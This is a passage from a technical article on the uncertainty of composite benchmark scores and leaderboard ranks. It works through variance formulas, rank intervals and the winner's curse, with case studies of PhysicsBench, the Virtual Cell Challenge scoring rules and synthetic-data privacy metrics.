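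Corrections are least reliable for very small samples, where the bias is largest. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) measures Fréchet distances separately for groups of patients, some with few images. The paper tests extrapolation by estimating larger groups' full-sample distances from subsamples of 150 images. Extrapolation closed only 36% of the gap between the subsample and full-sample distances, because 150 images are far too few for 2,048 features. Without a reliable correction, a small group's images can look worse than a large group's even if the generator does equally well on both.

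## The uncertainty of a composite score and of a rank

Readers can't judge how certain a composite score or a rank is from each metric's error bar alone. The errors of several metrics can add up or cancel in a composite, and a model's rank depends on its competitors' errors as well as its own.

### The variance of a weighted sum

If each normalised score $s_k$ misses its true value by an error $e_k$, the composite misses its own by $\sum_k w_k e_k$. Squaring this sum and averaging over repetitions gives the variance of the composite:

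$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \sum_k w_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s_k) + 2\sum_{k<l} w_k w_l\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_k, s_l).$$

The covariance of two scores is their correlation multiplied by both standard errors. Suppose each metric has a weight of one third, and generator B's scores for distance, utility and attack success have standard errors of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. With the fixed anchors used earlier, these correspond to standard errors of 0.2 units of distance, about 0.008 in utility and 0.03 in attack success.

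| How the three errors are related | Standard error of the composite |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.022 |
| All perfectly correlated | 0.033 |
| Attack score always errs in the opposite direction to the other two | 0.007 |

Averaging the three standard errors gives 0.033 in every case, which is right only if the errors are perfectly correlated. Assuming independence makes the error bar too small when results are positively correlated, as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) points out, and too large when they are negatively correlated. With synthetic data the correlation could easily be negative, because a training run that copies more of its training rows will tend to score better on distance and worse on privacy.

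The formula also shows where more measurement would help. If the errors are independent, attack success contributes 82% of the composite's variance. Halving its standard error would reduce the composite's standard error from 0.022 to 0.014, while halving those of the other two metrics would only reduce it to 0.021.

The effect of an error on a geometric mean depends approximately on the error's size relative to its score. Generator A has an attack score of only 0.20, so an error of 0.06 is 30% of it. With the same three independent standard errors, A's arithmetic mean has a standard error of 0.022 and its geometric mean has one of about 0.054.

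### Combining the metrics within each run

Evaluators usually don't need to estimate any covariances. If they measure every metric on every run, they can compute the composite for each run and take the standard error of those composites. Here are five invented training runs of a generator much like B, with all scores already scaled.

| Run | Distance score | Utility score | Attack score | Composite |
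|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.753 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.747 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.787 |

The three columns of scores have standard errors of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06, as before. But the composites have a standard error of 0.011, half of what it would be if the metrics were independent, because the runs with the worst privacy were among the best on the other two metrics.

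This method needs metrics from the same runs. If the evaluator attacked one set of trained generators and measured utility on another, no run has a complete composite. If the two sets share nothing else that varies, their errors are independent and the formula without covariances applies. If the evaluator attacked only one trained generator because attacks take a lot of compute, no formula can estimate from the data how privacy varies with retraining.

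Scaling that depends on the comparison pool can also distort standard errors. If scores are min-max scaled within each run, a generator that ranks first on distance in every run always scores exactly 1, so its standard error on distance appears to be zero. Runs of different generators also have no natural pairing, so the scores depend on which runs the evaluator happened to group together. A better method is to draw runs at random for each generator, average them, rescale the whole pool and recompute every composite, repeating this at least a thousand times. Scaling with fixed anchors instead of the pool's minimum and maximum avoids the problem.

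### These datasets or datasets like them

The claim that model X is better than model Y on five particular datasets needs a different error bar from the claim that X is better on datasets like them. Suppose X leads Y by 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03 on three datasets and trails by 0.01 and 0.03 on the other two, for an average lead of 0.02. Each difference comes from five paired runs and has a standard error of 0.005.

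Only the error within each dataset matters for the claim that X is better on these five datasets. The standard error of the average lead is then $0.005/\sqrt5 \approx 0.002$, and X is clearly better. The claim about similar datasets treats the five as a sample, and another five might have included more of the kind on which Y wins. The standard deviation of the five differences is 0.039, so the standard error is $0.039/\sqrt5 \approx 0.017$. This already includes the noise between runs, which is part of each difference.

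| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval for X's lead |
|---|---|---|
| These five datasets | 0.002 | 0.015 to 0.025 |
| Datasets like these | 0.017 | −0.028 to 0.068 |
| All 25 differences treated as independent | 0.007 | 0.005 to 0.035 |

The last row shows the common mistake of pooling five runs on each of five datasets into 25 numbers and dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{25}$. The resulting interval excludes zero, but it is too wide for the claim about these five datasets and far too narrow for the claim about other datasets.

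Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured how large these sources of variation are for multilingual language models. They split the variance of a model's scores into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \nu^2 + \sigma^2 + \tau^2,$$

where $\nu^2$ is the variance between languages, $\sigma^2$ comes from the model's random answers or retraining, and $\tau^2$ comes from the choice of test items. On a question-answering test in 12 languages, scored from 0 to 100, four models had standard deviations of 5 to 12 points between languages. Random answers and the choice of items together contributed only about 0.7 to 1.5 points in a typical language.

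Variation between languages partly cancels when two models are compared, as it does with hard test items, so the uncertainty of the comparison depends on how much the difference between the models varies. Sälevä and colleagues tested this on 61 datasets for recognising names in text. They fine-tuned each of three models separately on each dataset and also on all the datasets combined. They compared the results both with the datasets held fixed and with random subsets of ten datasets.

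| Comparison | Lead in points | Lead in standard errors, 61 fixed datasets | Lead in standard errors, random sets of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glot500: combined over separate training | 2.01 | 3.97 | 1.35 |
| mBERT: separate over combined training | 3.60 | 9.99 | 0.73 |

Part of this drop comes from having fewer datasets. Scaling the results for ten datasets back up to 61 gives roughly 3 standard errors for Glot500 and 1.7 for mBERT. The larger lead looked overwhelming on the fixed benchmark, but it is the less certain of the two on new datasets because it varies much more from one dataset to the next.

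### Bootstrap and hierarchical models for aggregates

A median over datasets or an average of ranks has no convenient formula for its standard error, but the bootstrap can estimate its uncertainty. The evaluator resamples the results with replacement, repeats the whole calculation each time, and measures the spread of the recomputed aggregates. The resampling has to include everything assumed to be random in the claim, so a claim about new datasets requires resampling datasets as well as runs or test items.

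Longjohn and colleagues applied this to 16 pretrained vision models on the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. They resampled the test images within each task but kept the tasks and trained models fixed. Sup-Rotation-100% ranked first with an average accuracy of 68.0%, against 67.6% for Sup-Exemplar-100%. The interval for the difference was −0.1 to 0.8 points, so the results don't establish which model is better, even on these 19 tasks.

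They then rescaled each task's accuracies using the lowest and highest values in the resamples as endpoints. Sup-Exemplar-100% now led by 1.1 points, with an interval of 0.0 to 2.1. A bootstrap with either scaling method alone would not have shown this reversal, because it measures the uncertainty from the test images and treats the choice of scaling as fixed.

These intervals may be too wide. Longjohn and colleagues had only the accuracy for each task, so they simulated the individual answers, and simulated answers can't show whether two models fail on the same images. If the models do, their scores are correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 would be enough to make the 1.1-point lead significant.

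A Bayesian hierarchical model takes another approach. It assumes that a model's true accuracies on different tasks come from a common distribution, which is estimated from all the tasks together. If that distribution is a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the estimate for a task with $Y$ correct answers out of $N$ is

$$\frac{\alpha + Y}{\alpha + \beta + N}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 50$, for instance, 18 correct answers out of 20 give an estimate of 57%, while 1,800 out of 2,000 give 88%. Estimates for small tasks move much closer to the typical accuracy, so a few lucky answers affect the aggregate less.

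Longjohn and colleagues illustrate the advantage of a hierarchical model over the bootstrap with two models that both score exactly 50% on tasks with 10,000 and 20,000 questions. On a third task with 200 questions, model A gets 100 right and model B gets 115. B is truly better only on this third task. The bootstrap interval for A's average accuracy minus B's runs from −0.059 to 0.010, which includes zero. The hierarchical model's interval runs from −0.021 to −0.003, entirely below zero, which correctly indicates that B is better.

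The example is weaker evidence for the hierarchical model than it seems, because the prior already favours B. The prior is equivalent to assuming that, on every task, B had already answered about 2,100 of 4,000 questions correctly and A had answered 2,000. This raises B's estimates on the two large tasks above their true value of 50%. On the vision benchmark, with a vague prior, the hierarchical model gave nearly the same intervals as the bootstrap. The hierarchical model is most useful when some tasks are small and there is outside evidence for the prior.

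A map of which weights favour which model can also take standard errors into account. Longjohn and colleagues map all possible weights for three categories of task and leave a region grey wherever the top two models are within two standard errors of each other. The model Rotation is sixth in the overall average but comes first when tasks about the structure of a scene get most of the weight.

The same calculation works for generators A and B, whose composites are equal when privacy has a weight of about 0.20. If both have independent standard errors of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06 on the three metrics, the difference between their composites is within two standard errors of zero for privacy weights from about 0.14 to 0.27. Someone whose preferred weight is in that range has no good evidence for choosing either generator over the other.

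### Intervals for ranks

How much an error in a score changes a model's rank depends on how close the other models' scores are. The same error can move a model ten places in a crowded part of the leaderboard and none where its neighbours are far away. An evaluator can estimate a rank's uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test items, using the same resample for all models, and recording each model's rank each time.

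In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) did this for a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which tests 173 coding systems on 500 tasks. Two systems tied for first place with 79.2%, and a third had 78.8%. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third in 26.4%. An interval containing 80% of each leader's ranks ran from 1 to 6. For the two systems tied for ninth place, it ran from 5 to 21.

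Xu and colleagues also group systems into tiers in which all the systems' rank intervals have at least one rank in common. The top tier had 13 members with 80% intervals and 24 with 95% intervals, so a published tier is hard to interpret without knowing which percentage was used.

The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when models are tied or nearly tied. Suppose two models are equally good, but one happened to score a point higher. Each resample is drawn from the observed scores, so this chance lead carries over and the higher-scoring model comes out ahead too often. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with them. To reduce this problem, Xu and colleagues draw 268 tasks in each resample instead of 500. The extra noise makes a small observed gap matter less.

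Neuhof and Benjamini build their own intervals from paired tests, correcting for the number of comparisons. If two of ten models are significantly better than model X and five are significantly worse, X's interval runs from third to fifth place. These intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, even with ties. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same counting method and distinguishes intervals that are each right 95% of the time from a set that is right for all models at once 95% of the time. Anyone who picks out the most interesting model after seeing the ranking needs intervals that are right for all models at once.

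Even a strict interval is usually valid only if the evaluator computes it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. People who keep checking a live leaderboard and stop when the leader looks secure will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) therefore constructs sets of ranks that remain valid no matter how often someone checks them.

Rank intervals also depend on whether the claim is about the datasets already tested or about new ones. Neuhof and Benjamini compute one interval per dataset, then combine them into a range for the model's rank on a new dataset from the same source. They applied this to TabArena, which uses 51 datasets to compare 44 models that predict values in tables. The leaderboard's overall rating placed one nearest-neighbour model above five others, but the rank ranges showed every nearest-neighbour model consistently near the bottom.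 The settings guaranteed only 45% coverage on a new dataset, so these ranges describe typical performance and don't rule out exceptions.

When there are several metrics, Neuhof and Benjamini recommend combining them into a composite before ranking. The resulting rank interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to form the composite, which can be the larger part of the total uncertainty. In the question-answering experiment by Sälevä and colleagues, Clarus-7B beat gemma2-9B in 75.5% of resamples under the arithmetic mean over languages, but in only 5.1% under the geometric mean. The geometric mean penalises uneven scores, and Clarus-7B's scores were much more uneven across languages. The paper's table numbers the ranks from the lowest score upwards.

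### The winner's curse

The score of the top model is usually too high, even if every model's score is unbiased. If ten generators all have a true composite of 0.75, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.022, the highest of the ten scores will be about 0.784 on average. The winner is the generator with the most favourable error, and its score would tend to fall back towards 0.75 in a new set of runs. This effect, called the winner's curse, is strongest when many models are close together. A generator far ahead of the rest would win with almost any error, so its score would be nearly unbiased.

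Xu and colleagues estimate the bias from the same resamples they use for ranks. They compare the winner's score in each resample with that system's score on all the tasks. They average the excess and scale it down, because a sample of 268 tasks is noisier than the full 500. On SWE-bench Verified, this lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and the two largest corrections were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

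To check the method, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after, so the correction removes most of the bias, but not all. It accounts only for the choice of tasks, not for variation from new answers or new judges.

In 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated bias of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a new record should exceed the old one by more than the bias. This warning is useful, but the test is rough because the old record was probably inflated too. A paired comparison of the two systems on the same tasks would test directly whether the new one is better.

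An ordinary confidence interval around the winning score is also wrong, because its formula doesn't account for selecting that model as the winner. The simplest remedy is to make the intervals wide enough to hold for all models at once. With normal errors, a 90% interval for a single model chosen in advance extends 1.64 standard errors on each side, while the intervals for ten models must extend 2.58. But widening the interval to account for seven models that never had a chance of winning seems wasteful.

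Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, developed a correction that depends mainly on the models scoring close to the winner. If three of the ten models were close and the other seven were far behind, the interval would need only about 2.13 standard errors. As the runners-up fall further behind, the corrected interval approaches the ordinary one. It can also extend further below the winning score than above it, which makes sense because that score is more likely to be too high than too low.

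The same method gives a set of models that contains the truly best one with 90% confidence. Zrnic and Fithian applied it to votes from Chatbot Arena. When they measured models by average win rate, the set contained six models, including the old and fairly weak GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they used Bradley-Terry scores, which account for the strength of each opponent, the set contained only ChatGPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo was probably in the first set because it had faced weaker opponents. A valid interval can therefore still lead to the wrong choice of models if the aggregate is badly chosen.

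### A lead that disappeared: PhysicsBench

*PhysicsBench* (Lee, Jeong and Kang, 2026) compares 66 models that generate engineering designs or predict how designs will behave. It has seven tasks and four sizes of training set, with a leaderboard for each of the 28 combinations. Its ranking method, BenchRank, compares each pair of models on all the quality metrics and gives less weight to metrics that agree with each other. It then applies PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, so that a win over a strong model counts for more. The best model on each leaderboard gets a score of 100.

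The published leaderboard for generating three-dimensional shapes from 50 training examples uses one training run per model. It puts DeepSDF first, with a 42.33% gap in total score between the top two models. When Lee and colleagues averaged up to three runs per model, the gap shrank to 0.38%, practically a tie, and DeepSDF was no longer first.

The case is striking partly because BenchRank scores exaggerate how much a gap means. A model's score depends on which models it is compared with and has no physical unit, so a lead of 42% doesn't mean that the shapes were 42% better, or show how often the model would win again. Lee and colleagues published single runs for this task because 4 of its 84 combinations of model, dataset and training size lacked a repeat, and they didn't want to average some models and not others. That was fair, since single-run scores are noisier than averages, and a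 model with a noisier score has a better chance of coming first by luck. But they could have published the averages next to the single runs.

Most of the other results were stable, and averaging over runs changed the winner on only this one of the 28 leaderboards. In image generation, the leader was typically 48.5% ahead of the runner-up, while a model's score typically varied by 1.2% between runs. All three runs produced the same winners. But the leaderboards show no confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell which leads would be likely to hold in another run.

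Lee and colleagues also checked how much the rankings depended on the ranking method. The table gives the average Kendall correlation with the original ranking, where 1 means the same order.

| What changed | Average correlation with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| BenchRank's settings | 0.98 |
| Averages over runs wherever repeats existed | 0.97 |
| Borda count instead of BenchRank | 0.75 |
| Mean of min-max scores instead of BenchRank | 0.72 |

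Changing the aggregation rule therefore reordered the models far more than retraining them did. Error bars over runs would not have shown this, because the rule is the same in every run. For three-dimensional shapes, both simpler rules agreed well with BenchRank, at 0.90. Agreement was lowest, at about 0.3, for predicting single numbers from tables and time series, but that ranking combines two groups of models that had no test datasets in common.

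Lee and colleagues count the low correlations in BenchRank's favour because agreement was lowest where they expect simple averages to fail. But two rules can disagree when both are wrong, so showing that BenchRank ranks models better would require an outside test, such as whether engineers get more usable designs from the models it ranks first.

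## Cases in which an average named the wrong winner

When two ways of ranking models disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Sometimes there is better evidence, such as a winning model whose output is useless for the stated purpose, or an obvious right answer that the average misses.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025

The Arc Institute launched the Virtual Cell Challenge to find out whether a model can stand in for a laboratory experiment. In this experiment, researchers suppress one gene in a batch of cells and measure how the activity of about 18,000 genes changes. The institute did this for 300 genes in one line of human stem cells. Entrants received the results for 150 genes, a live leaderboard used another 50, and the final ranking used the remaining 100. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025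 Wrap-Up*, which describes three metrics:

- **Mean absolute error (MAE)** is the average gap between predicted and measured gene activity.
- **The differential expression score (DES)** measures how many of the genes that really changed are on the model's list of changed genes.
- **The perturbation discrimination score (PDS)** measures whether the predicted effect of suppressing a gene is closer to the measured effect for that gene than to the effects for other genes. Guessing gives about 0.5.

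The organisers scaled each metric against a baseline that predicts the same thing for every suppressed gene, namely the average effect in the training data. A participant, lcmchris, in *virtual cell challenge*, gives the baseline's results as 0.027 for MAE, 0.106 for DES and 0.514 for PDS. Matching the baseline scored 0 and a perfect prediction scored 1:

$$s_{\text{PDS}} = \max\!\Big(0, \tfrac{\text{PDS}-0.514}{0.486}\Big),\quad s_{\text{DES}} = \max\!\Big(0, \tfrac{\text{DES}-0.106}{0.894}\Big),\quad s_{\text{MAE}} = \max\!\Big(0, \tfrac{0.027-\text{MAE}}{0.027}\Big).$$

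The final score was the plain average of the three, so each had a nominal weight of one third. But raising PDS by 0.01 added 0.0069 to the final score, while raising DES by 0.01 added only 0.0037. The second-place team noticed that PDS counted about twice as much as DES and designed its model accordingly.

Lowering MAE by 0.01 would have added 0.12, far more than either, but only for a model that already matched the baseline, and almost none did. The baseline makes cautious predictions, which keeps its average error small, and much of the remaining error is measurement noise that no model can predict. MAE therefore had an effective weight of zero for nearly every team.

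The organisers had decided not to penalise results below the baseline because a model that did badly on one metric might still do well on the others. That concern was reasonable, but the rule meant that a team whose error was already above 0.027 could make it a hundred times larger without penalty, and could gain on the other two metrics by doing so.

### Why larger predictions scored better

PDS measured distance as the sum of absolute differences over genes. Suppose only four genes are measured, and a model predicts the effect of suppressing gene P. It predicts the right direction of change for the first two genes, but it also predicts changes in the other two that don't occur.

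| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of suppressing P | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Measured effect of suppressing Q | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction for P | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Prediction for P, multiplied by 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

The original prediction is 4 away from P's measured effect and 3.5 away from Q's, so PDS scores it as closer to the wrong gene. Multiplying the prediction by 10 changes these distances to 36 and 39.5, so PDS scores it as correct even though its mean absolute error has risen from 1 to 9.

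For gene $g$, let $p_g$ be the predicted change and $t_g$ a measured one. If the model multiplies its prediction by a large enough factor $c$,

$$|c\,p_g - t_g| = c\,|p_g| - \mathrm{sign}(p_g)\,t_g.$$

The term $c\,|p_g|$ is the same whichever measured effect the prediction is compared with, so it cancels. The comparison depends only on how strongly each measured effect points in the predicted direction. In the example, P's effect scores 2 + 2 = 4 and Q's scores 0.5, so the two distances differ by 3.5.

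Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, showed that this happens with real data. They used the measured effects of suppressing each of 115 genes in one cell line as predictions for the challenge's stem cells. PDS was barely above 0.5 with the challenge's distance, but close to 0.8 with cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. Scaling up the predictions made the challenge's version of PDS rise sharply and then level off.

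Liu and colleagues describe this as a property of the distance rather than a hack. They have a point, because scaling up a prediction with a random direction would leave PDS near 0.5. But they also had a stake in the question, since their team came third in the challenge with predictions it had scaled to improve PDS. A scaled-up prediction may also identify the right gene and still be useless as a substitute for a measurement.

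Before the contest ended, *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) pointed out that MAE would normally have limited such tricks. It also mentioned reports that transformed random data sometimes outscored the best models. Scaling can't explain such a result on PDS. If the reports are accurate, the cause was more likely a weakness in DES, or an early error in the PDS code that the organisers later fixed.

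Lapierre reports in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that the winning entry, from BioMap Research, had an MAE more than 37 times the baseline's. This was the lowest MAE in the top ten. The contest was meant to produce models whose output could be used in place of an experiment. BioMap's model won under the published rules and clearly contained biological information, but nobody could use its output that way.

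The failure here came from the normalisation, which gave every result worse than a certain level the same score of 0. The averaging worked as intended. Counting the entries with a score of exactly 0 on each metric would have shown the problem as soon as the leaderboard opened.

Lapierre, who also took part, found a second fault in the scale. Lapierre split the real cells into two halves, used one to predict the other, and got a DES of only about 0.39, because many of the "changed" genes were noise. A model as good as a repeat of the experiment would therefore have scored about 0.32 on the scaled DES, although the formula treated 1 as attainable.

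### A second prize and a different winner

When the organisers saw that MAE had stopped affecting the results, they thought it was too late to change the scoring fairly. They added a Generalist Prize instead, also worth $100,000. They took the 50 final entries with the highest challenge scores, ranked them on seven metrics and averaged each entry's ranks. The four new metrics were AUPRC, which measures how well a model separates genes that change from genes that don't, and three correlations between predicted and measured effects. A team from Altos Labs won the prize.

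*PRiMeFlow* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the winning model, reports all seven metrics for the model's best version and for three other leading generalists. The table shows how these four entries score under several rules, assuming that the baseline values were about the same for the final test. Mean ranks cover only these four entries, and 1 is the best rank.

| Entry | DES | PDS | MAE | Challenge score | Score without clipping | Mean rank, seven metrics | Mean rank without MAE |
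|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xBio | 0.305 | 0.811 | 0.770 | 0.28 | −8.9 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| Mean Predictors | 0.305 | 0.741 | 6.723 | 0.23 | −82.4 | 2.57 | 2.33 |
| Shippers | 0.354 | 0.699 | 0.231 | 0.22 | −2.3 | 2.71 | 2.83 |
| Altos Labs | 0.228 | 0.747 | 0.086 | 0.21 | −0.5 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

Altos Labs is last under the challenge's own formula but first by mean rank. Its predictions are also by far the closest to the measured values, although their error is about three times the baseline's.

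Lapierre considers clipping the contest's biggest mistake and notes that all of the top 50 would have had negative scores without it. But removing the limit and changing nothing else would have ranked the four entries in the same order as their MAE, and the baseline, with a score of 0, would have beaten them all. A limit at −1 wouldn't have helped either, since all four entries score below −1 on MAE. Teams would have built different models under different rules. A maximum permitted error, such as twice the baseline's, would have been simpler than any of these formulas.

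The Generalist Prize ranking depends on which metrics are included, so it doesn't prove that mean rank is the right rule. Without MAE, xBio and Mean Predictors tie for first place in this group of four. Without AUPRC, xBio ties with Altos Labs. There was also reason to doubt AUPRC. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, by Turbine, the company behind Mean Predictors, reports that AUPRC gave unexpectedly high scores to models that predict an average over cells. Mean Predictors, one such model, scored 0.582 on AUPRC, against 0.266 for Altos Labs.

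The faulty score also determined which entries were compared, because only the 50 entries with the best challenge scores were eligible. A team that had worked on MAE and ignored the tricks could have been excluded. A mean rank is also almost as insensitive to absurd values as a clipped score. The MAE of Mean Predictors is 78 times that of Altos Labs and 9 times that of xBio, but Mean Predictors ranks only one place below xBio on that metric.

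### The 2026 scoring

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) concludes from the first contest that a narrow scoring rule encourages teams to optimise the metric rather than the biology. The second contest used a plain average of six metrics and a harder task, with six cell lines for which entrants saw no data on suppressed genes. Arc Institute's scoring software, *cell_eval2*, sets the baseline's result to 0 and a repeat experiment's result to 1. The organisers got the repeat experiment's result by scoring one half of the real cells against the other, as Lapierre had done.

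The next table gives the approximate anchors and the top three teams' scaled results on the final test, both from *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The final leaderboard, published on 20 November 2026, lists 807 teams.

| Metric | What it measures | Raw value for 0 | Raw value for 1 | Illumina AI | FlowState | X-team |
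|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pds | Whether a prediction is closest to the right gene's effect | 0.500 | 0.955 | 0.831 | 0.836 | 0.735 |
| mse | Error in average gene activity | 0.989 | 0.036 | 0.684 | 0.363 | 0.468 |
| nmae | Error in the size of real changes | 1.001 | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.329 | 0.304 |
| fid | Whether changes have the predicted direction | 0.513 | 0.813 | 0.191 | 0.169 | 0.066 |
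| reach | How far down the model's list of genes the directions stay right | 0.072 | 0.968 | 0.429 | 0.313 | 0.319 |
| jac | Overlap between the lists of changed genes | 0.029 | 0.399 | 0.064 | −0.002 | 0.067 |
| Average | | | | 0.440 | 0.335 | 0.326 |

Illumina (2026) announced that its BioInsight AI Lab had won. This result is much more robust than the one in 2025. Illumina's entry beats FlowState on every metric except pds, where it trails by 0.005, and X-team on every metric except jac, where it trails by 0.003. If the other five metrics were weighted equally, pds would need more than 96% of the total weight to put FlowState first, and jac would need about 98% to put X-team first.

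Second place is less secure, because FlowState leads X-team by less than 0.01 and leaving out either pds or fid would reverse their order. The advertised prizes for second and third place were $50,000 and $25,000.

The new scale fixes two of the old faults. Replicate anchors account for measurement noise, so a perfect overlap of gene lists is no longer the target. The new pds uses cosine similarity, so multiplying a prediction by 10 doesn't change the score.

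But mse still can't fall below 0. Wang and colleagues give an approximation for its raw value,

$$u \approx 1 - 2\rho c + \rho^2,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity between predicted and measured effects and $\rho$ is the size of the predicted effects relative to the measured ones. With a similarity of 0.3, the best choice is to predict effects of only 0.3 times the true size, which gives a raw error of 0.91 and a scaled score of about 0.08. Effects of the correct size give an error of 1.4, which scores 0. So does every relative size above about 0.58.

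Wang and colleagues, who used AI agents to search for better models, ran into this limit. In one run, all 108 complete results scored 0 on mse, so the score did not show whether a change had reduced or increased the error. After a researcher on the team noticed this, the agents added the raw error as a separate target. The next new best entry, which also combined several other improvements, scored above 0 on mse and rose from 508th place to 291st.

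The limit did less damage than the one in 2025 because another metric, nmae, also measures the size of errors. Wang and colleagues mention no lower limit for nmae, so it should penalize inflated predictions.

### A copy of the training data

*Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis Algorithms* (Du and Li, 2025) points out that sharing the original data gives the best fidelity and utility, as it did in Ketata and colleagues' comparison. A team that ignored privacy could therefore win a contest for synthetic tables without training a generator.

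Generators that almost copy their training data are a more realistic worry. Du and Li evaluated eight types of generator on 12 datasets and found that TabDDPM nearly reached the practical upper limit for both fidelity and utility, but had a significant risk of revealing who was in the training data. Adding a formal privacy guarantee removed its advantage. An average of fidelity and utility would therefore have ranked TabDDPM highly even for users who needed synthetic data for privacy. The mistake in such a case is the choice of metrics, and changing the scaling or the type of mean would not fix it.

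Scoring a copy of the training data alongside the generators is one way to test a benchmark's composite score. In the running example with generators A, B and C, the copy would have a distance of 0, a utility of 0.92 and an attack success of 1.0. On the fixed anchors, these become scores of 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.667.

| Generator | Distance score | Utility score | Attack score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
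| B | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.752 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.725 |
| Copy of the training data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.667 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.651 |

The copy loses to B and C but beats A, even though A produces some new rows. It would also beat a generator with a respectable 0.65 on all three metrics. If privacy has a weight of $w$ and the other two metrics share the rest, the copy scores $1-w$ and beats all three generators whenever $w$ is below about 0.25. Anyone who agrees that a copy should never win can rule out those weights without deciding exactly how much privacy should count. Weights above 0.25 can still be wrong for other reasons.

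### Which real data to compare with

Fidelity can also favour copying when the evaluator uses the training data as the reference. Du and Li note that evaluators can measure closeness either to the training data or to real data that the generator never saw. Suppose a column has a variance of 1, the training set has $n$ rows, and the fidelity metric is the squared difference between the column's averages in the training set and the synthetic data, so lower scores are better. A copy of the training set scores exactly 0. A perfect generator, which draws $n$ new rows from the true distribution, scores $2/n$ on average because both averages contain random error.

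When both are compared with $n$ held-out rows, each scores $2/n$ on average, so the copy no longer has an unfair advantage. But it still does as well as the other, so a held-out set can't replace a privacy metric.

Held-out rows can also help detect copying directly. The evaluator splits the real table into two random halves, trains the generator on one, and finds the closest real row to each synthetic row. About 50% of these closest rows will come from the training half if the generator has learned only general patterns, and nearly all of them will if it has copied its training rows.

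The comparison detects wholesale copying well but can easily miss a small amount. If a generator copies 10% of its rows and is otherwise perfect, the share is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50, or 55%, compared with 50% for no copying. The generator has still completely failed to protect the few people whose records it copied. Yao and colleagues' attacks on data that had passed distance checks are a reason to treat a good result here as weak evidence.

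Fidelity can also mislead when privacy isn't an issue. The generators in *Beyond Marginals* had similar column-by-column fidelity but very different utility. Some of the variation in utility reflects differences between datasets, but it is far too large to make column-by-column fidelity a safe basis for choosing training data. The obvious check is to train a predictive model on each generator's output.

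### Averaging distances to several datasets

Suppose two hospitals want one generator that serves both, but can't share their patient records. Each measures the distance from the generator's output to its own records, and they average the two results. For some distances, this is equivalent to pooling the records and measuring one distance, but not for the Fréchet distance.

It works for squared kernel distances. A kernel distance turns each sample into a list of features, possibly a very long one, and compares the average features of two sets. Let $g$ be the average features of the generator's output, $a_j$ those of dataset $j$ out of $J$ equally large datasets, and $\bar a$ the average of all the $a_j$. Then

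$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|g-a_j\|^2 = \|g-\bar a\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|a_j-\bar a\|^2.$$

This follows from writing $g-a_j$ as $(g-\bar a)-(a_j-\bar a)$ and expanding the square. The cross terms vanish because the differences $a_j-\bar a$ add up to zero. The first term on the right is the squared distance to the pooled data, whose average features are $\bar a$. The second term doesn't depend on the generator, so it adds the same amount to every generator's score and can't change the ranking. For datasets of unequal size, the result holds if both averages weight each dataset by its number of rows.

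The Fréchet distance uses standard deviations, and the average of two standard deviations is generally not the standard deviation of the pooled data. For a generator with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ on a single feature, the two calculations are

$$\text{average} = (m-\bar m)^2 + (s-\bar s)^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad \text{pooled} = (m-\bar m)^2 + (s-s_{\text{pool}})^2,$$

where $\bar m$ and $\bar s$ are the averages of the datasets' means and standard deviations. The pooled variance $s_{\text{pool}}^2$ is the average variance within the datasets plus the variance between their means. The more the datasets differ, the more $s_{\text{pool}}$ exceeds $\bar s$.

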